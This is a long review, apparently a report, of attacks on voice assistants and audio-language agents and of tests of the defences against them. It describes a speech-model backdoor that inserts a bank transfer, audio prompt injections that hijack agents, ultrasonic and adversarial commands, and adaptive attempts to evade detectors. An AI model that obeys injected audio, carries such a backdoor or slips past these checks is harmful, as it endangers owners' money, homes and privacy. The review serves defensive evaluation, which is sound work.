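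The bank test used only Dench's voice, which may have suited the attack unusually well. In a simpler test, where the compromised Whisper had to replace the transcript with a fixed phrase, the backdoor worked on 90% of her recordings but only 50% to 68% of four other actors' recordings. Results also varied between training runs, most of all for GPT-4o working from Whisper's transcripts. For some targets, people with similar voices also set off the backdoor, which would make the backdoor easier to discover.

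The attack requires access to the model during its training, for example through a dishonest employee or a tampered copy that a company downloads and builds into its product. This access is hard to get, but one success could affect every device that uses the tampered model. Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper but not reliably from Qwen.

Checking the speaker's voice wouldn't help, because the right person is speaking. The agent also has little basis for rejecting the added request, since it arrives as part of the user's message. In a cascade, however, the request appears in the transcript. An owner who had to approve the transfer on a screen would have a good chance of spotting it.

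### What a tool trace leaves out

A tool trace is the sandbox's record of the calls an agent made. Xu and colleagues distinguish choosing a tool, running it and confirming that it had the intended external effect. Sandbox tests cover the choice and simulate the run. The table shows how much their definitions of success still vary.

| Study | How the attacker reaches the agent | What counted | Result |
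|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, local models | Altered recording | Correct call to a simulated tool | 79–96%, depending on the task |
| Chen and colleagues, commercial agents | Recording sent as a file | Tool misuse, using recordings that had worked locally | 41–65% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sound mixed with the user's speech | Agent followed the attacker, with a model helping to judge | 27–69%, depending on the model |
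| Krčo and colleagues | Speech model compromised in advance | Simulated transfer, once the instruction was in the transcript | 48–95% |
| Lin and colleagues | No attacker | At least one unauthorised or misattributed call | 22–72% of conversations |

Permissions are the largest omission from the attack studies. Their agents generally start with working access to every tool, while a real owner may never have linked an email account, and a real bank may ask for a code before it moves $5,000. An attack that succeeds 69% of the time in a sandbox always fails if the owner hasn't connected the account it needs, though the sandbox rate could be roughly accurate for an owner who has connected everything and turned off the checks.

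Products also have safeguards that a bare model lacks, such as spending limits, confirmation screens and alerts. For the sandbox figures, this makes it hard to accept Liu and colleagues' claim that readers can treat their results as "realistic lower bounds". The claim is also hard to reconcile with their own warning that the traces don't prove a real product would carry out the same action. The Doubao test shows that a product's safeguards can fail, but not how often they would work on other devices.

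Real use could also be riskier than the sandbox in some respects, because these tests mostly score one attempt or one conversation. An attacker in the same room can try again, and an agent with long-term memory might store a false instruction and act on it days later.

The models also change quickly. None of these attack studies covers GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live or Grok Voice 3.0, and the benchmark that covers them had no attacker. Wang and colleagues note that makers often compress or adapt a model to fit a phone or speaker, so knowing the model's name isn't enough to know what a device is running. An update could remove a weakness, as seems to have happened when Siri stopped responding to commands hidden in songs, or introduce a new one. The published percentages apply to the versions tested at the time, and only a new test can show whether they still hold.

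## Tests of detectors for injected sound

A detector tries to recognise injected sound before the assistant acts on it. In their 2023 survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish detectors that only warn the user from complete defences, which also stop the attack from working. They list 43 papers on detection alone and 16 on complete defences. A warning is of little use if the voice agent has already carried out the command, such as opening a door.

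Several detectors scored above 90% in their designers' own tests. Those scores are weak evidence of how a detector would do on a different phone, in a noisier room or against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Traces of the microphone's distortion

The squaring that turns an ultrasonic command back into speech also leaves a residue. If v(t) is the waveform of the hidden command, the signal that remains after filtering is roughly proportional to

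v(t) + ½·v(t)²

The v(t) term is the speech the attacker wants the assistant to recognise. The squared term is the residue, and a person speaking aloud produces hardly any of it.

The DolphinAttack paper reports a test of a simple classifier on "Hey Siri" in 12 synthetic voices. Each voice was recorded twice, once played aloud and once injected as ultrasound. The classifier was trained on ten of the 24 recordings and got all of the other 14 right, including seven attacks. But a detector that catches only 65% of attacks would still catch seven out of seven about one time in 20. The test shows that injected speech differs measurably from ordinary speech, but it is too small to establish how reliably a detector would catch attacks.

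Roy and colleagues designed a more careful detector, LipRead, which they published in *Inaudible Voice Commands* along with their long-range attack. It combines three measurements:

- **Power below 50 hertz.** Voices contain almost no sound this low, but squaring a voice creates some. Fans, air conditioners and wind create it too, so this measurement alone caused false alarms.
- **Correlation with the voice.** The low rumble from an injected command rises and falls with the strength of the voice's basic pitch. The rumble of a fan doesn't.
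- **Skew.** A squared number is never negative, so the residue makes the peaks on one side of the waveform taller. Ordinary speech swings about equally in both directions.

Roy and colleagues tested LipRead on five hours of human commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones. It detected 99% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When they also played 130 household noises at four volumes, LipRead still missed almost no attacks, but it raised more false alarms when the noise was extremely loud.

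The LipRead researchers then tried to defeat their own detector. An attacker can add low-pitched noise to hide the correlation, but this increases the power below 50 hertz, which LipRead also measures. They made 4,000 altered signals, 500 of them carefully designed, and compared them with real speech on the first two measurements. Some came too close to real speech, so the researchers added the skew measurement. The final version stayed more than 99% accurate against four kinds of added noise.

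Few detectors in this field have had such a thorough adaptive test, but the people who built LipRead also chose the evasions. They acknowledged that they had no proof it would withstand every attack. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) argued in *EarArray* that a sophisticated attacker can remove the kind of traces LipRead relies on.

### LipRead on other phones

Roy and colleagues expected one version of LipRead to work on every device without retraining. Ning and colleagues checked this while studying defences against METAATTACK. They rebuilt LipRead and ran 30 rounds of tests on several phones in a quiet laboratory.

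LipRead succeeded more than 90% of the time on five phones, including an iPhone 12 and two models of iPhone 13. On the other four, an iPhone 14 Pro, a Redmi K50 Ultra and two Google Pixels, it succeeded at most about 63% of the time. With 30 rounds per phone, that is at least 28 successes against at most 19, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The iPhone 14 Pro was also the phone that METAATTACK reached most easily, so LipRead did badly on the phone whose owner would most need a detector.

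This is probably because microphones distort sound in different ways, so the residue is stronger on some phones than on others. The rebuilt detector may also have differed from the original. Ning and colleagues reported no false positives, and two of them also worked on a competing defence. Even so, their result is a good reason to doubt that a threshold chosen on one phone will suit another.

NormDetect, a later detector, looks for features of normal speech that are missing from attack audio. In principle, it could catch attacks its designers had never seen, and according to *MetaGuardian* it doesn't need much data. But *MetaGuardian* also cites NormDetect in arguing that detectors based on signal features transfer poorly between microphones. A model of normal speech still has to learn how that speech sounds through a particular microphone.

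### Comparing several microphones

EarArray uses the way sound travels and ignores the residue. Air absorbs high-pitched sound faster than low-pitched sound. Over a distance Δd, the strength of a sound falls to

E(d + Δd) = E(d)·e^(−a·Δd)

where a is the absorption rate. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on DolphinAttack, take the rate to grow with the square of the frequency. A tone at 25 kilohertz has 50 times the frequency of one at 500 hertz, so the air absorbs it at about 2,500 times the rate.

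The smart speaker's body also blocks ultrasound, which mostly hits the side facing the source, while low-pitched sound bends around the device and reaches every side at similar strength. Over the few centimetres between two microphones, this blocking probably matters more than absorption. In a simulation of a speaker-sized cylinder, almost no energy from 25-kilohertz sound reached the far side, while 500-hertz sound was nearly even on all sides.

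EarArray compares the strength of the recovered command at each microphone and uses a classifier to decide whether the differences are too large for ordinary speech. It identified ultrasonic commands with 99% accuracy and the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got these results on two microphone arrays they built, one with three microphones to imitate a phone and one with five to imitate a smart speaker.

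Commercial products are less suited to EarArray. It needs at least three microphones, and the Google Home on the researchers' list had two. The microphones should ideally face different directions, but the listed smart speakers had them all on the top surface. Most phones don't let an app record from each microphone separately, so only the phone's maker could install the detector.

An earlier experiment also raises doubts about EarArray. Before settling on LipRead, Roy and colleagues tried comparing the microphones of an Amazon Echo and a Google Home, and at first the comparison reliably separated attacks from speech. Then they used two ultrasound sources in different places, which evened out the differences, and the check failed. EarArray uses more information than that check, so the same trick might not work on it, but it is the obvious one for an independent team to try.

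Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems*, also used a microphone array. They objected that earlier defences had treated each attack separately, and they aimed to detect replayed speech, synthetic speech, hidden commands, ultrasound and adversarial audio with one system. This makes sense for a product, because an attacker whose ultrasound is blocked can switch to another method. Comparing the microphones' signals might also reveal commands carried by light, as Sugawara and colleagues suggested.

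### Jamming the command

A detector that switches off the microphone stops the attack but also stops the owner from using the assistant. *SUAD* describes a defence meant to avoid this. The phone continuously plays a faint, very high-pitched jamming signal through its own loudspeaker. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone's distortion mixes the two sounds and brings both into the audible range, so the assistant receives garbled speech. Without an attack, the jamming stays too high-pitched to interfere with the owner's voice.

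The jamming has to work whenever an attack starts and whatever frequency it uses. The researchers therefore trained a single signal on many simulated attacks, shifting each in time and frequency. They adjusted the signal until a speech recogniser got more than 70% of the characters wrong.

In tests from 50 centimetres, the jamming blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake a phone with DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and the team's own attack through solid surfaces. The blocking rate stayed above 98% when the researchers varied the attack's frequency, and changed little when they varied its timing. Ordinary spoken wake words still worked while the jamming was on.

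These are the best results for any ultrasonic defence that leaves the assistant usable, but the tests were limited. They covered only waking the phone, so they don't show how well the jamming would disrupt a longer command to an assistant already awake. The researchers also kept adjusting the signal until it worked on every sample in their test set, so it may work less well on other samples. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the jamming. Such an attacker could at least record the signal, since the phone plays it all the time.

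Continuous ultrasound may have side effects. Zhang and colleagues objected to earlier cancelling systems partly because studies had linked constant ultrasound to headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and because it repels cats and dogs. *SUAD* uses much less power because its loudspeaker and microphone are close together, but its signal is at 18 kilohertz, which some children and young adults can hear.

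### Checking a transcript by damaging the sound

Adversarial audio needs different detectors because the altered sound is already in the audible range and may carry no trace of microphone distortion. Many of these detectors rely on the fact that small changes to adversarial audio can make the attack fail.

WaveGuard uses this weakness to detect altered recordings. It transcribes a recording, slightly damages the sound, transcribes it again and compares the two transcripts. It can damage the sound by rounding its values, reducing and restoring its sampling rate, filtering it, or rebuilding it from a simplified model of speech. WaveGuard measures the difference by the character error rate, which is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original transcript. If "lock" becomes "clock", the rate is one in four, or 25%. The transcript of ordinary speech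 should keep most of its words, while that of an altered recording may revert to what a person would hear.

Other checks test for consistency over time by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In ordinary speech the two nearly match, but a change designed to work on the whole recording may fail when the recogniser receives only part of it.

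A third approach compares the transcripts that different recognisers produce from the same audio. MVP-EARS, a detector that *MetaGuardian* mentions, looks for mismatches between them. This could work well, since audio altered to fool one recogniser rarely fools another by chance, but it would probably do worse against attacks designed to transfer between recognisers, such as Devil's Whisper.

All three checks rely on the attacker not having prepared for them. Carlini and Wagner made their files survive mild damage by making the change louder, and an attacker who knows which kind of damage a detector uses may be able to do the same. The detector would still help, because people would be more likely to notice the louder change.

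An altered sound that still works after being played across a room has already withstood more distortion than most of these checks add. The checks are therefore likely to be weakest against over-the-air attacks, the main concern for a smart speaker, and should be more useful for recordings that a user uploads.

### WaveGuard on an audio-language model

Chen and colleagues tested whether WaveGuard could detect AudioHijack, their attack on audio-language models. These models don't necessarily transcribe sound, so the researchers compared the models' next-word predictions before and after damaging the recording.

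They reported the results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". A detector gives each recording a suspicion score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean recording:

AUC = P(score of attack > score of clean recording)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but also means that a detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical.

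All four kinds of damage gave an AUC below 0.6. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because AudioHijack disguises its changes as echo, which such mild damage doesn't remove. They had not designed the attack to evade WaveGuard. The researchers had to replace WaveGuard's comparison of transcripts with a less stable signal, so the result doesn't show that the original WaveGuard fails on ordinary speech recognisers.

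They had more success when they hid some of the sound from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. The AUC was 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how much they hid. At the threshold where the detector missed attacks as often as it flagged clean recordings, both error rates were between 21% and 36%. At that threshold, a user who gave the assistant ten clean recordings would get at least two false alarms on average.

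### Asking the model to protect itself

The easiest defence is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues added a prompt with examples of normal and hijacked requests, then played recordings made to attack the unprotected model. The attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. The exceptions were refusing requests and delivering malicious links.

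Liu and colleagues, who built the AudioAgentSecurity benchmark, tried two other prompt defences on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and these also helped only somewhat. They suggest that a prompt comes too late because the model has already processed the user's voice and the attacker's as one mixture. Two teams using different attacks and models have now found prompt defences weak.

A developer can also have the model check whether its own response matches what the user asked for. In Chen and colleagues' test, this check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. It did better when the response was openly malicious, but it almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or ignore the audio, since an unhelpful answer can still look like an honest one.

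Even the 4% false alarm rate would be a problem in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recordings contain an attack. The review would catch 28 of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms, or more than 140 for every attack caught.

### Looking inside the model

Chen and colleagues got their best results by examining the model's attention, a set of weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences each word of the response. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention to the recording and away from the user's request. For every part of the model that computes attention, the researchers calculated

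D = W_recording − W_request

where each W is the attention that the response pays to that part of the input. They reduced the resulting list of differences to a few numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were real.

The researchers then tested an adaptive attacker, who made recordings that pulled the model's attention less strongly. The detector caught 69% of these attacks, down from 93%, and only 90% of its alarms were real. The change lowered the attack's own success rate by no more than ten percentage points.

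The share of alarms that are real depends on the share of test recordings that are attacks. If half the recordings were attacks, the figures correspond to a false positive rate of about 2% without an adaptive attacker and nearly 8% with one.

Attention is still the most promising signal for these models, partly because an attacker can't easily hijack a response without affecting attention. But the detector needs access to the model's internal weights while the model runs. A company that rents a model through an API usually lacks that access, so the provider would have to run the detector.

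### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues built a detector for commands that somebody plays while the user is talking. It is called CADV, short for Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification. The software first separates the recording into a main voice and whatever else it contains. If the leftover sound is loud enough, CADV turns each track into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compares the lists by the angle between them:

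similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

A value near 1 means the voices are alike. The threshold changes with the loudness of the second track, because quiet sound gives a less reliable description. Finally, a speech recogniser transcribes the second track to check for a possible instruction rather than just laughter or a cough. CADV blocks the request only if the second track passes the loudness check, comes from a different voice and contains a possible command. It doesn't need a recording of the owner's voice in advance.

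The researchers applied CADV to the ten attack methods in their benchmark:

| Attack method | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ultrasonic commands | 81.55% | 33.95% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| Other high-frequency commands | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
| Noise-like texture | 48.95% | 6.18% |
| Changed speed | 42.32% | 20.36% |
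| Scrambled spectrum | 32.95% | 2.32% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.59% | 0.68% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% |

The average success rate fell from 49% to 14%. But an attacker can choose the method, so the most successful one, ultrasonic commands, is a better guide to the remaining risk. Its success rate fell from 82% to 34%. Liu and colleagues write that CADV detects these commands especially well, which is hard to reconcile with the table, since at least a third of them must have got past the detector to succeed.

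CADV's false positives depended heavily on the background noise. The researchers mixed 200 harmless requests with noise recorded in each of six places. CADV wrongly flagged none of the requests at a station, one in street traffic, two on a bus and three in a park. It flagged 28 (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a meeting room where several people were talking. None of the six places was a home, but a living room with the television on may resemble the meeting room more than the park, because other voices are speaking whole sentences.

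At the meeting-room rate, a household that makes 30 requests a day would have more than ten blocked. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm suspicious requests, though they acknowledge this has a drawback. They also expect CADV to be less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's voice, but they didn't test this. A command played while the user is silent might also get through, because there would be no second voice to compare it with.

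According to the paper's abstract, tests on the Doubao phone also showed that the defence was reliable, but the detailed results from the phone cover only the attacks.

### Which results have held up

The table compares the detectors that have published results. The last row covers the acoustic fingerprints that Amazon uses against its own advertisements. They belong here because they also reject unwanted sound, although Amazon didn't build them to stop attackers.

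| Detector | Attack tested | Tested on | Independent replication | Adaptive attacker | False positives | Known deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack classifier | Ultrasonic wake word | 14 recordings | None known | No | 0 of 7 | None known |
| LipRead | Ultrasonic commands | 12 hours of recordings | Over 90% on five phones; about 63% or less on four | Yes, by its designers; over 99% accuracy | 2% of alarms | None known |
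| EarArray | Ultrasonic commands | Two purpose-built arrays | None known | Two sources defeated an earlier, simpler check | Included in 99% accuracy | None known |
| SUAD jamming | Three ultrasonic attacks | Phones, at 50 cm | None known | No | No effect on spoken wake words | None known |
| Warning prompts | Altered recordings; sound mixed with speech | Two audio-language models | Two teams found similar weakness | No | Not reported | None known |
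| Self-review | Altered recordings | One audio-language model | None known | No | 4% | None known |
| Adapted WaveGuard | Altered recordings | Audio-language models | None known | No; AUC already below 0.6 | Too many at any useful threshold | None known |
| Attention | Altered recordings | Audio-language models | None known | Yes, by its designers; caught 69%, down from 93% | 2% of alarms; 10% with adaptive attacker | None known |
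| CADV | Ten kinds of mixed-in command | 11 models, simulated sound | None known | No | 0% to 35%, depending on place | None known |
| Amazon's fingerprints | Amazon's own advertisements | Echo | Schönherr and colleagues examined it | No | Some wrong matches | Yes |

LipRead is the only one of these attack detectors whose success another team has tried to reproduce, and in that test it worked on five of nine phones. It is reasonable to believe that injected sound leaves a residue and that software can often find it, but the claim that one detector suits every device has not held up. It is better established that warning prompts are weak, because two teams found this independently.

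The high scores for EarArray and the jamming are plausible because both methods rely on well-understood physics, but each score comes from a single team working under favourable conditions. The results for attention and CADV are more informative than headline scores alone because the researchers also reported the conditions in which their own detectors did badly.

Developers could run several detectors together, as Chen and colleagues recommend. An attacker would then have to evade all of them at once, but there would also be more false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 4% of clean recordings would together flag nearly 8% if their errors were independent.

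Outsiders can do little to fill the gaps. *MetaGuardian* lists smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei as not giving outside software access to their audio. A researcher can record the same attack on a phone or a test board, but the detector might behave differently with a speaker's own microphones. The manufacturers could easily test detectors on their own speakers and may have done so privately.

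### Fixing the hardware

A microphone that didn't respond to ultrasound would make most of the ultrasonic detectors unnecessary. The 2017 DolphinAttack paper recommended such microphones, giving the one in the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. It also proposed a circuit that would detect an ultrasonic command before the filter and subtract it from the signal, which in theory leaves ordinary speech unchanged.

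No large maker seems to have announced a phone or speaker with either fix. The iPhone 6 Plus is a poor design to copy because it also struggled to pick up quiet speech. A maker could have changed the microphones in its newer products without saying so, and only a test of those products would reveal it.

*MetaGuardian* proposes a passive cover that fits over the microphone opening and needs no power or software. It contains tiny cavities that absorb sound, much as a bottle resonates at one note when somebody blows across it. The frequency that a cavity absorbs is approximately

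f = v / [4(h + r)]

where v is the speed of sound (343 metres a second), h is the depth of the cavity and r is the radius of its neck. If h and r add up to 4.3 millimetres, the cavity absorbs sound at about 20 kilohertz. Each cavity covers only a narrow band, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kilohertz would normally take about 13 of them. The researchers placed three so close together that they affected one another, which widened their bands enough to cover the whole range.

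The cover also contains a coiled channel that distorts sound between 2 and 4 kilohertz, which is meant to disrupt adversarial audio while leaving speech clear enough to recognise. The cover is opaque, so it can also block light. The team tested it on nine commercial devices against five adversarial attacks, three ultrasonic attacks and one laser attack. They report that it stopped all the adversarial and ultrasonic attacks within the ranges that earlier studies had considered practical, and gave some protection against the laser.

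A cover avoids several problems of detectors. It acts before the microphone distorts the sound, so differences between microphones should matter less, and it raises no alarms. But it could make the owner harder to understand, especially from across a room. It may also do little against commands that travel through a table, since SurfingAttack worked even with the phone's microphone opening blocked.

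## Tests of speaker checks, confirmation and limits on actions

A detector or a microphone cover may stop injected sound, but both let through ordinary speech, including a stranger's spoken orders. To block those orders, an assistant has to check who is speaking, ask for confirmation or refuse to do certain things by voice.

### How a speaker check works

Speaker verification checks from the sound of a voice whether the speaker is an enrolled user. The owner first records a few phrases, and the software accepts a new request if the voice is similar enough to those recordings. As with wake words, a stricter threshold causes more false rejections, for example when the owner has a cold. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

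In their 2023 survey, Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker can try to pass the speaker check by replaying a recording of the owner, generating speech from text in the owner's voice, or converting somebody else's speech into that voice. One system they describe needed only five seconds of a person's speech to copy the voice. Sugawara and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes pass with a ready-made synthetic voice instead of a copy of the owner's.

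A better speaker check won't necessarily reject a good clone, because the clone has the features that the check looks for. Developers therefore add a spoof check, which looks for signs that the speech came from a computer or a recording. The chance that an impostor passes both is

P(accepted) = P(passes speaker check) × P(passes spoof check, given that it passed the speaker check)

If a cloned voice passes the speaker check 90% of the time and then the spoof check 5% of the time, it will get through both 4.5% of the time. The spoof check does almost nothing against a stranger speaking live, so only the speaker check helps. The owner has to pass both checks too. If each accepts the owner 97% of the time and their errors are independent, a household that makes 30 requests a day will have nearly two refused each day on average.

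### Tests with cloned voices

ASVspoof is a series of challenges in which research teams compete to detect fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which used recordings from far more speakers than earlier editions, made in many places. The people who contributed fake speech tested it against stand-in detectors, so they were trying to fool this type of system but not the exact detectors that competed. One part of the challenge tested fake-speech detection alone, and the other tested it together with speaker verification.

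The final test included sixteen kinds of attack, among them generated speech, converted voices and adversarial audio, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The organisers also compressed the recordings in various ways, as phone networks and file formats do. The attacks badly compromised the organisers' baseline systems, but the competing teams' systems did substantially better. Detection can therefore improve a lot, but a maker can't assume that a standard detector will catch newer voice clones.

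*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fake ones. About 80% of the recordings in the test were therefore fake, which is very different from what a device hears in a home. If a detector misclassified 5% of each kind, almost 99% of its alarms in the test would be right. In a home that receives one cloned command among roughly 11,000 requests a year, the same detector would probably catch the clone but would also raise about 550 false alarms.

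*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists other weaknesses of ASVspoof 5. Crowdsourcing makes it harder to be sure that every clip has the right label, and the organisers haven't fully disclosed how some of the attacks work, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

The largest gap for smart speakers is that the sixteen attacks don't include speech replayed through a loudspeaker. A cloned command has to come out of a loudspeaker and cross a room, which might hide the traces of cloning or add new ones. The previous edition did test replayed speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports encouraging results overall, given that the teams had no matching training data. But replayed speech was difficult to detect in real rooms with varying conditions, and this was the part of the challenge closest to an attack on a smart speaker.

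### A person or a loudspeaker

Liveness detection checks whether speech comes from a live person or a loudspeaker. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. Its classifier needs only 97 measurements of each sound, few enough to run quickly on a small device.

Void had an equal error rate of 0.3% on the researchers' own data, which included about 255,000 samples from 120 people and 15 playback devices. On a public collection of about 18,000 samples, its rate was 11.6%. Some of the gap may reflect harder recordings, but a detector tuned on familiar equipment often does worse on other equipment, as LipRead did. With an 11.6% error rate, Void would wrongly refuse three or four requests a day in a household that makes 30.

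Void also detected all the ultrasonic commands in its tests and about 90% of the synthetic speech. Its detection rate was lowest, at about 86%, when the attacker had adjusted the balance of frequencies in the recording. That figure is the best guide to how well Void would work against an attacker who knows how it works.

In *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017) describe VAuth, a system that uses a motion sensor in a pair of glasses, earphones or a necklace to detect the vibrations of the wearer's body during speech. VAuth accepts a command only if those vibrations match the sound the microphone picked up. In tests with 18 people and 30 commands, it wrongly matched a sound to the wearer less than 0.1% of the time.

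A vibration match is much stronger evidence than the sound of a voice, because a clone played in the kitchen doesn't make the owner's chest vibrate. But everyone in the household would need to wear a sensor and keep it charged. VAuth also can't prevent accidents caused by the wearer's own speech, because the vibrations will match even when the assistant mistakes a remark to a friend for a request.

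### What makers use voice profiles for

Makers use voice profiles mainly to personalise their assistants. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists calendars, reminders, messages, music and news among the uses, and only the shopping entry mentions refusing anyone. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* also focuses on calendars, music and video. When a guest without a profile asks for a song, Google's assistant plays it through the account of the first person who set up Voice Match. Giving guests the same kind of access to a bank account would be dangerous.

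Some personal features depend on the voice check for security. Google Assistant withholds personal information from voices it doesn't recognise once the owner has linked a voice. But Google warns that a person with a similar voice might be able to see the owner's calendar or send an email. If nobody has linked a voice, and the person who set up the device allowed personal results, anyone can get them.

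Google's newer home assistant can answer questions about what the household's cameras have recorded, such as "What happened in my home today?", and the answers would be useful to a burglar. The household's managers can restrict camera searches to matched voices or open them to guests and children, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

Amazon gives Alexa skill developers a number showing how confident it is about who is speaking. According to Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, voice recognition alone gives a level below 400, and reaching 400 also requires a PIN. Amazon evidently doesn't consider a matching voice enough for the most sensitive requests.

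A skill can ask for level 400 and receive 200. The developer must decide what happens then and enforce it in the skill's own code. If the developer has made the PIN optional and the customer hasn't turned it on, Amazon's sample code completes the request without a PIN.

### Rules for purchases, locks and cars

Amazon leaves the checks on ordinary voice purchases to the owner. The owner can set a four-digit spoken code, as Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains, or turn voice purchasing off. The owner can also limit purchases to recognised voices, but Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* lists Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, skills and Amazon Pay transactions as excluded, so the limit apparently doesn't apply to them.

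Third-party skills have stricter rules. Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* requires a spoken code of at least four digits for skills that offer financial services, allow purchases over $100, or can unlock or disarm a device. The customer has to say the code in every new session, and after three wrong attempts in a row must link the account again and choose a new code. Three random guesses at a random four-digit code have a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, so the limit works well against guessing, but not against somebody who has overheard the code.

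The rules have two notable gaps. A code is optional for opening a garage door, although many garages lead into the house. The developer may also let customers opt out of using a code after they have set one up.

As an extra safeguard, Alexa can't unlock a door until the owner enables the feature in the app, according to a developer guide that Amazon updated in September 2026. An attacker outside therefore can't use the feature in a home where the owner never turned it on. When Alexa first became able to unlock doors, Consumer Reports found that owners had to re-enter their Amazon password and choose a PIN to enable the feature. Amazon's *Alexa, Arm My Security System* (2018) describes a similar arrangement for disarming burglar alarms.

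Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires a recognised voice plus either a PIN or a one-time password before a skill unlocks a car's doors. Carmakers can instead use their own PIN, with a reset after three wrong attempts. Sugawara and colleagues had found no limit on wrong attempts in the Ford service they tested through Google Assistant. For anything other than unlocking or disarming, Amazon lets the developer choose the level of checking.

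Some companies have ruled out certain actions altogether. Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta* quotes Google as saying that the Home extension in its Gemini app can't unlock a door. Instead, the app opens Google Home, or links to it, so that the user can finish there. SimpliSafe's *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate* says that a voice command can lock the company's smart lock, by arming the alarm, but can't unlock it. This rule blocks the riskier command, since a false command to unlock the door could let in a burglar, while a false command to lock it is usually a nuisance.

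A phone call can let a stranger listen to the room, but rules about money and entry don't clearly cover calls. Calling is built into Alexa, so the rules for skills don't cover it.

The simplest control is the device's mute switch, which blocks ultrasound, adversarial audio and ordinary voices equally well. But the owner can't use the assistant by voice until somebody presses the switch again, so it suits a bedroom at night or an empty house better than a kitchen at dinner time.

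### A spoken "yes" and a tap on a phone

Amazon's guide to PIN confirmation gives the example of a customer ordering a $5 taxi ride. Alexa states the price and asks whether to book, the customer says yes, and Alexa asks for the PIN, which the customer also says aloud. Asking whether to book helps with accidental orders, because a customer who never wanted a taxi can say no. It adds much less protection against an attacker, since anyone who can get an order to the microphone can usually get a "yes" there too. Esposito and colleagues did this with recorded commands on an Echo.

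A confirmation is more useful when it depends on something that the attacker can't supply through the microphone:

| Confirmation | What an attacker would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A spoken "yes" | A second word in the recording | Tested on an Echo; it failed |
| A question that changes each time | To hear the question and answer it in time | Reasoning |
| A fixed spoken PIN | To overhear or guess it | Guessing worked on a lock with no limit on attempts |
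| A one-time password, spoken | To learn a new code for each attempt | Mostly reasoning; one attack got a phone to read out such a code |
| A tap on an unlocked phone | The phone itself, or an owner who approves by mistake | Reasoning |

A one-time password is better than a fixed PIN because someone who overhears it can't reuse it later. But its safety depends on where the code arrives. Yan and colleagues made a phone's assistant read a one-time passcode aloud from a text message, so a code sent to a phone isn't really separate from the voice channel if anyone can ask the phone to read it.

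Requiring approval on an unlocked phone blocks this route, as long as the assistant can't press the button itself. The attacker can still make the request, but approving it takes a touch on a phone that has already checked its owner's fingerprint, face or passcode. The screen should also show the specific action, such as "Send $5,000 to this account?", rather than just "Confirm request?", so that the owner could spot a transfer added by a backdoor like the one Krčo and colleagues built.

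This advantage follows from how the two channels work, and a sound seems unlikely to get around it. How well approval works in a real home also depends on the person holding the phone.

### Whether people notice and accept the checks

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how often owners catch a wrong order when a home assistant asks them to confirm it. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging, since the surveys by Esposito, Zhang and their colleagues suggest that many owners overlook or misread a speaker's light, and the family in Portland apparently missed a spoken question. The AudioHijack sandbox tests couldn't measure how owners respond because they had no user to answer when a model asked for confirmation.

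How often an assistant asks for confirmation probably matters a great deal. A household that makes 30 requests a day would face almost 11,000 confirmations a year if the assistant asked about every one, and most people would presumably start agreeing without listening. If it asked only about purchases and doors, the same household might face one a day. This argument rests on common sense, but a maker could test it cheaply by occasionally asking volunteers to confirm something they hadn't requested.

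There is a little anecdotal evidence that some customers tolerate spoken PINs. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, in Google's user forum, ElPell worried about losing the ability to open the garage by voice from the car. Another customer, who rides a motorcycle, called PIN control a must-have. Both were complaining that Google had removed the action instead of protecting it, not that they had to say a PIN. Two forum posts can't establish what most customers want, but they are a reason not to assume that people always prefer fewer checks.

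An email sent after an action is easier to tolerate because it doesn't interrupt the user. Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* says that the service provider emails customers after an order or booking. The email records the action but does not prevent it, so it helps only if the owner reads it in time to cancel.

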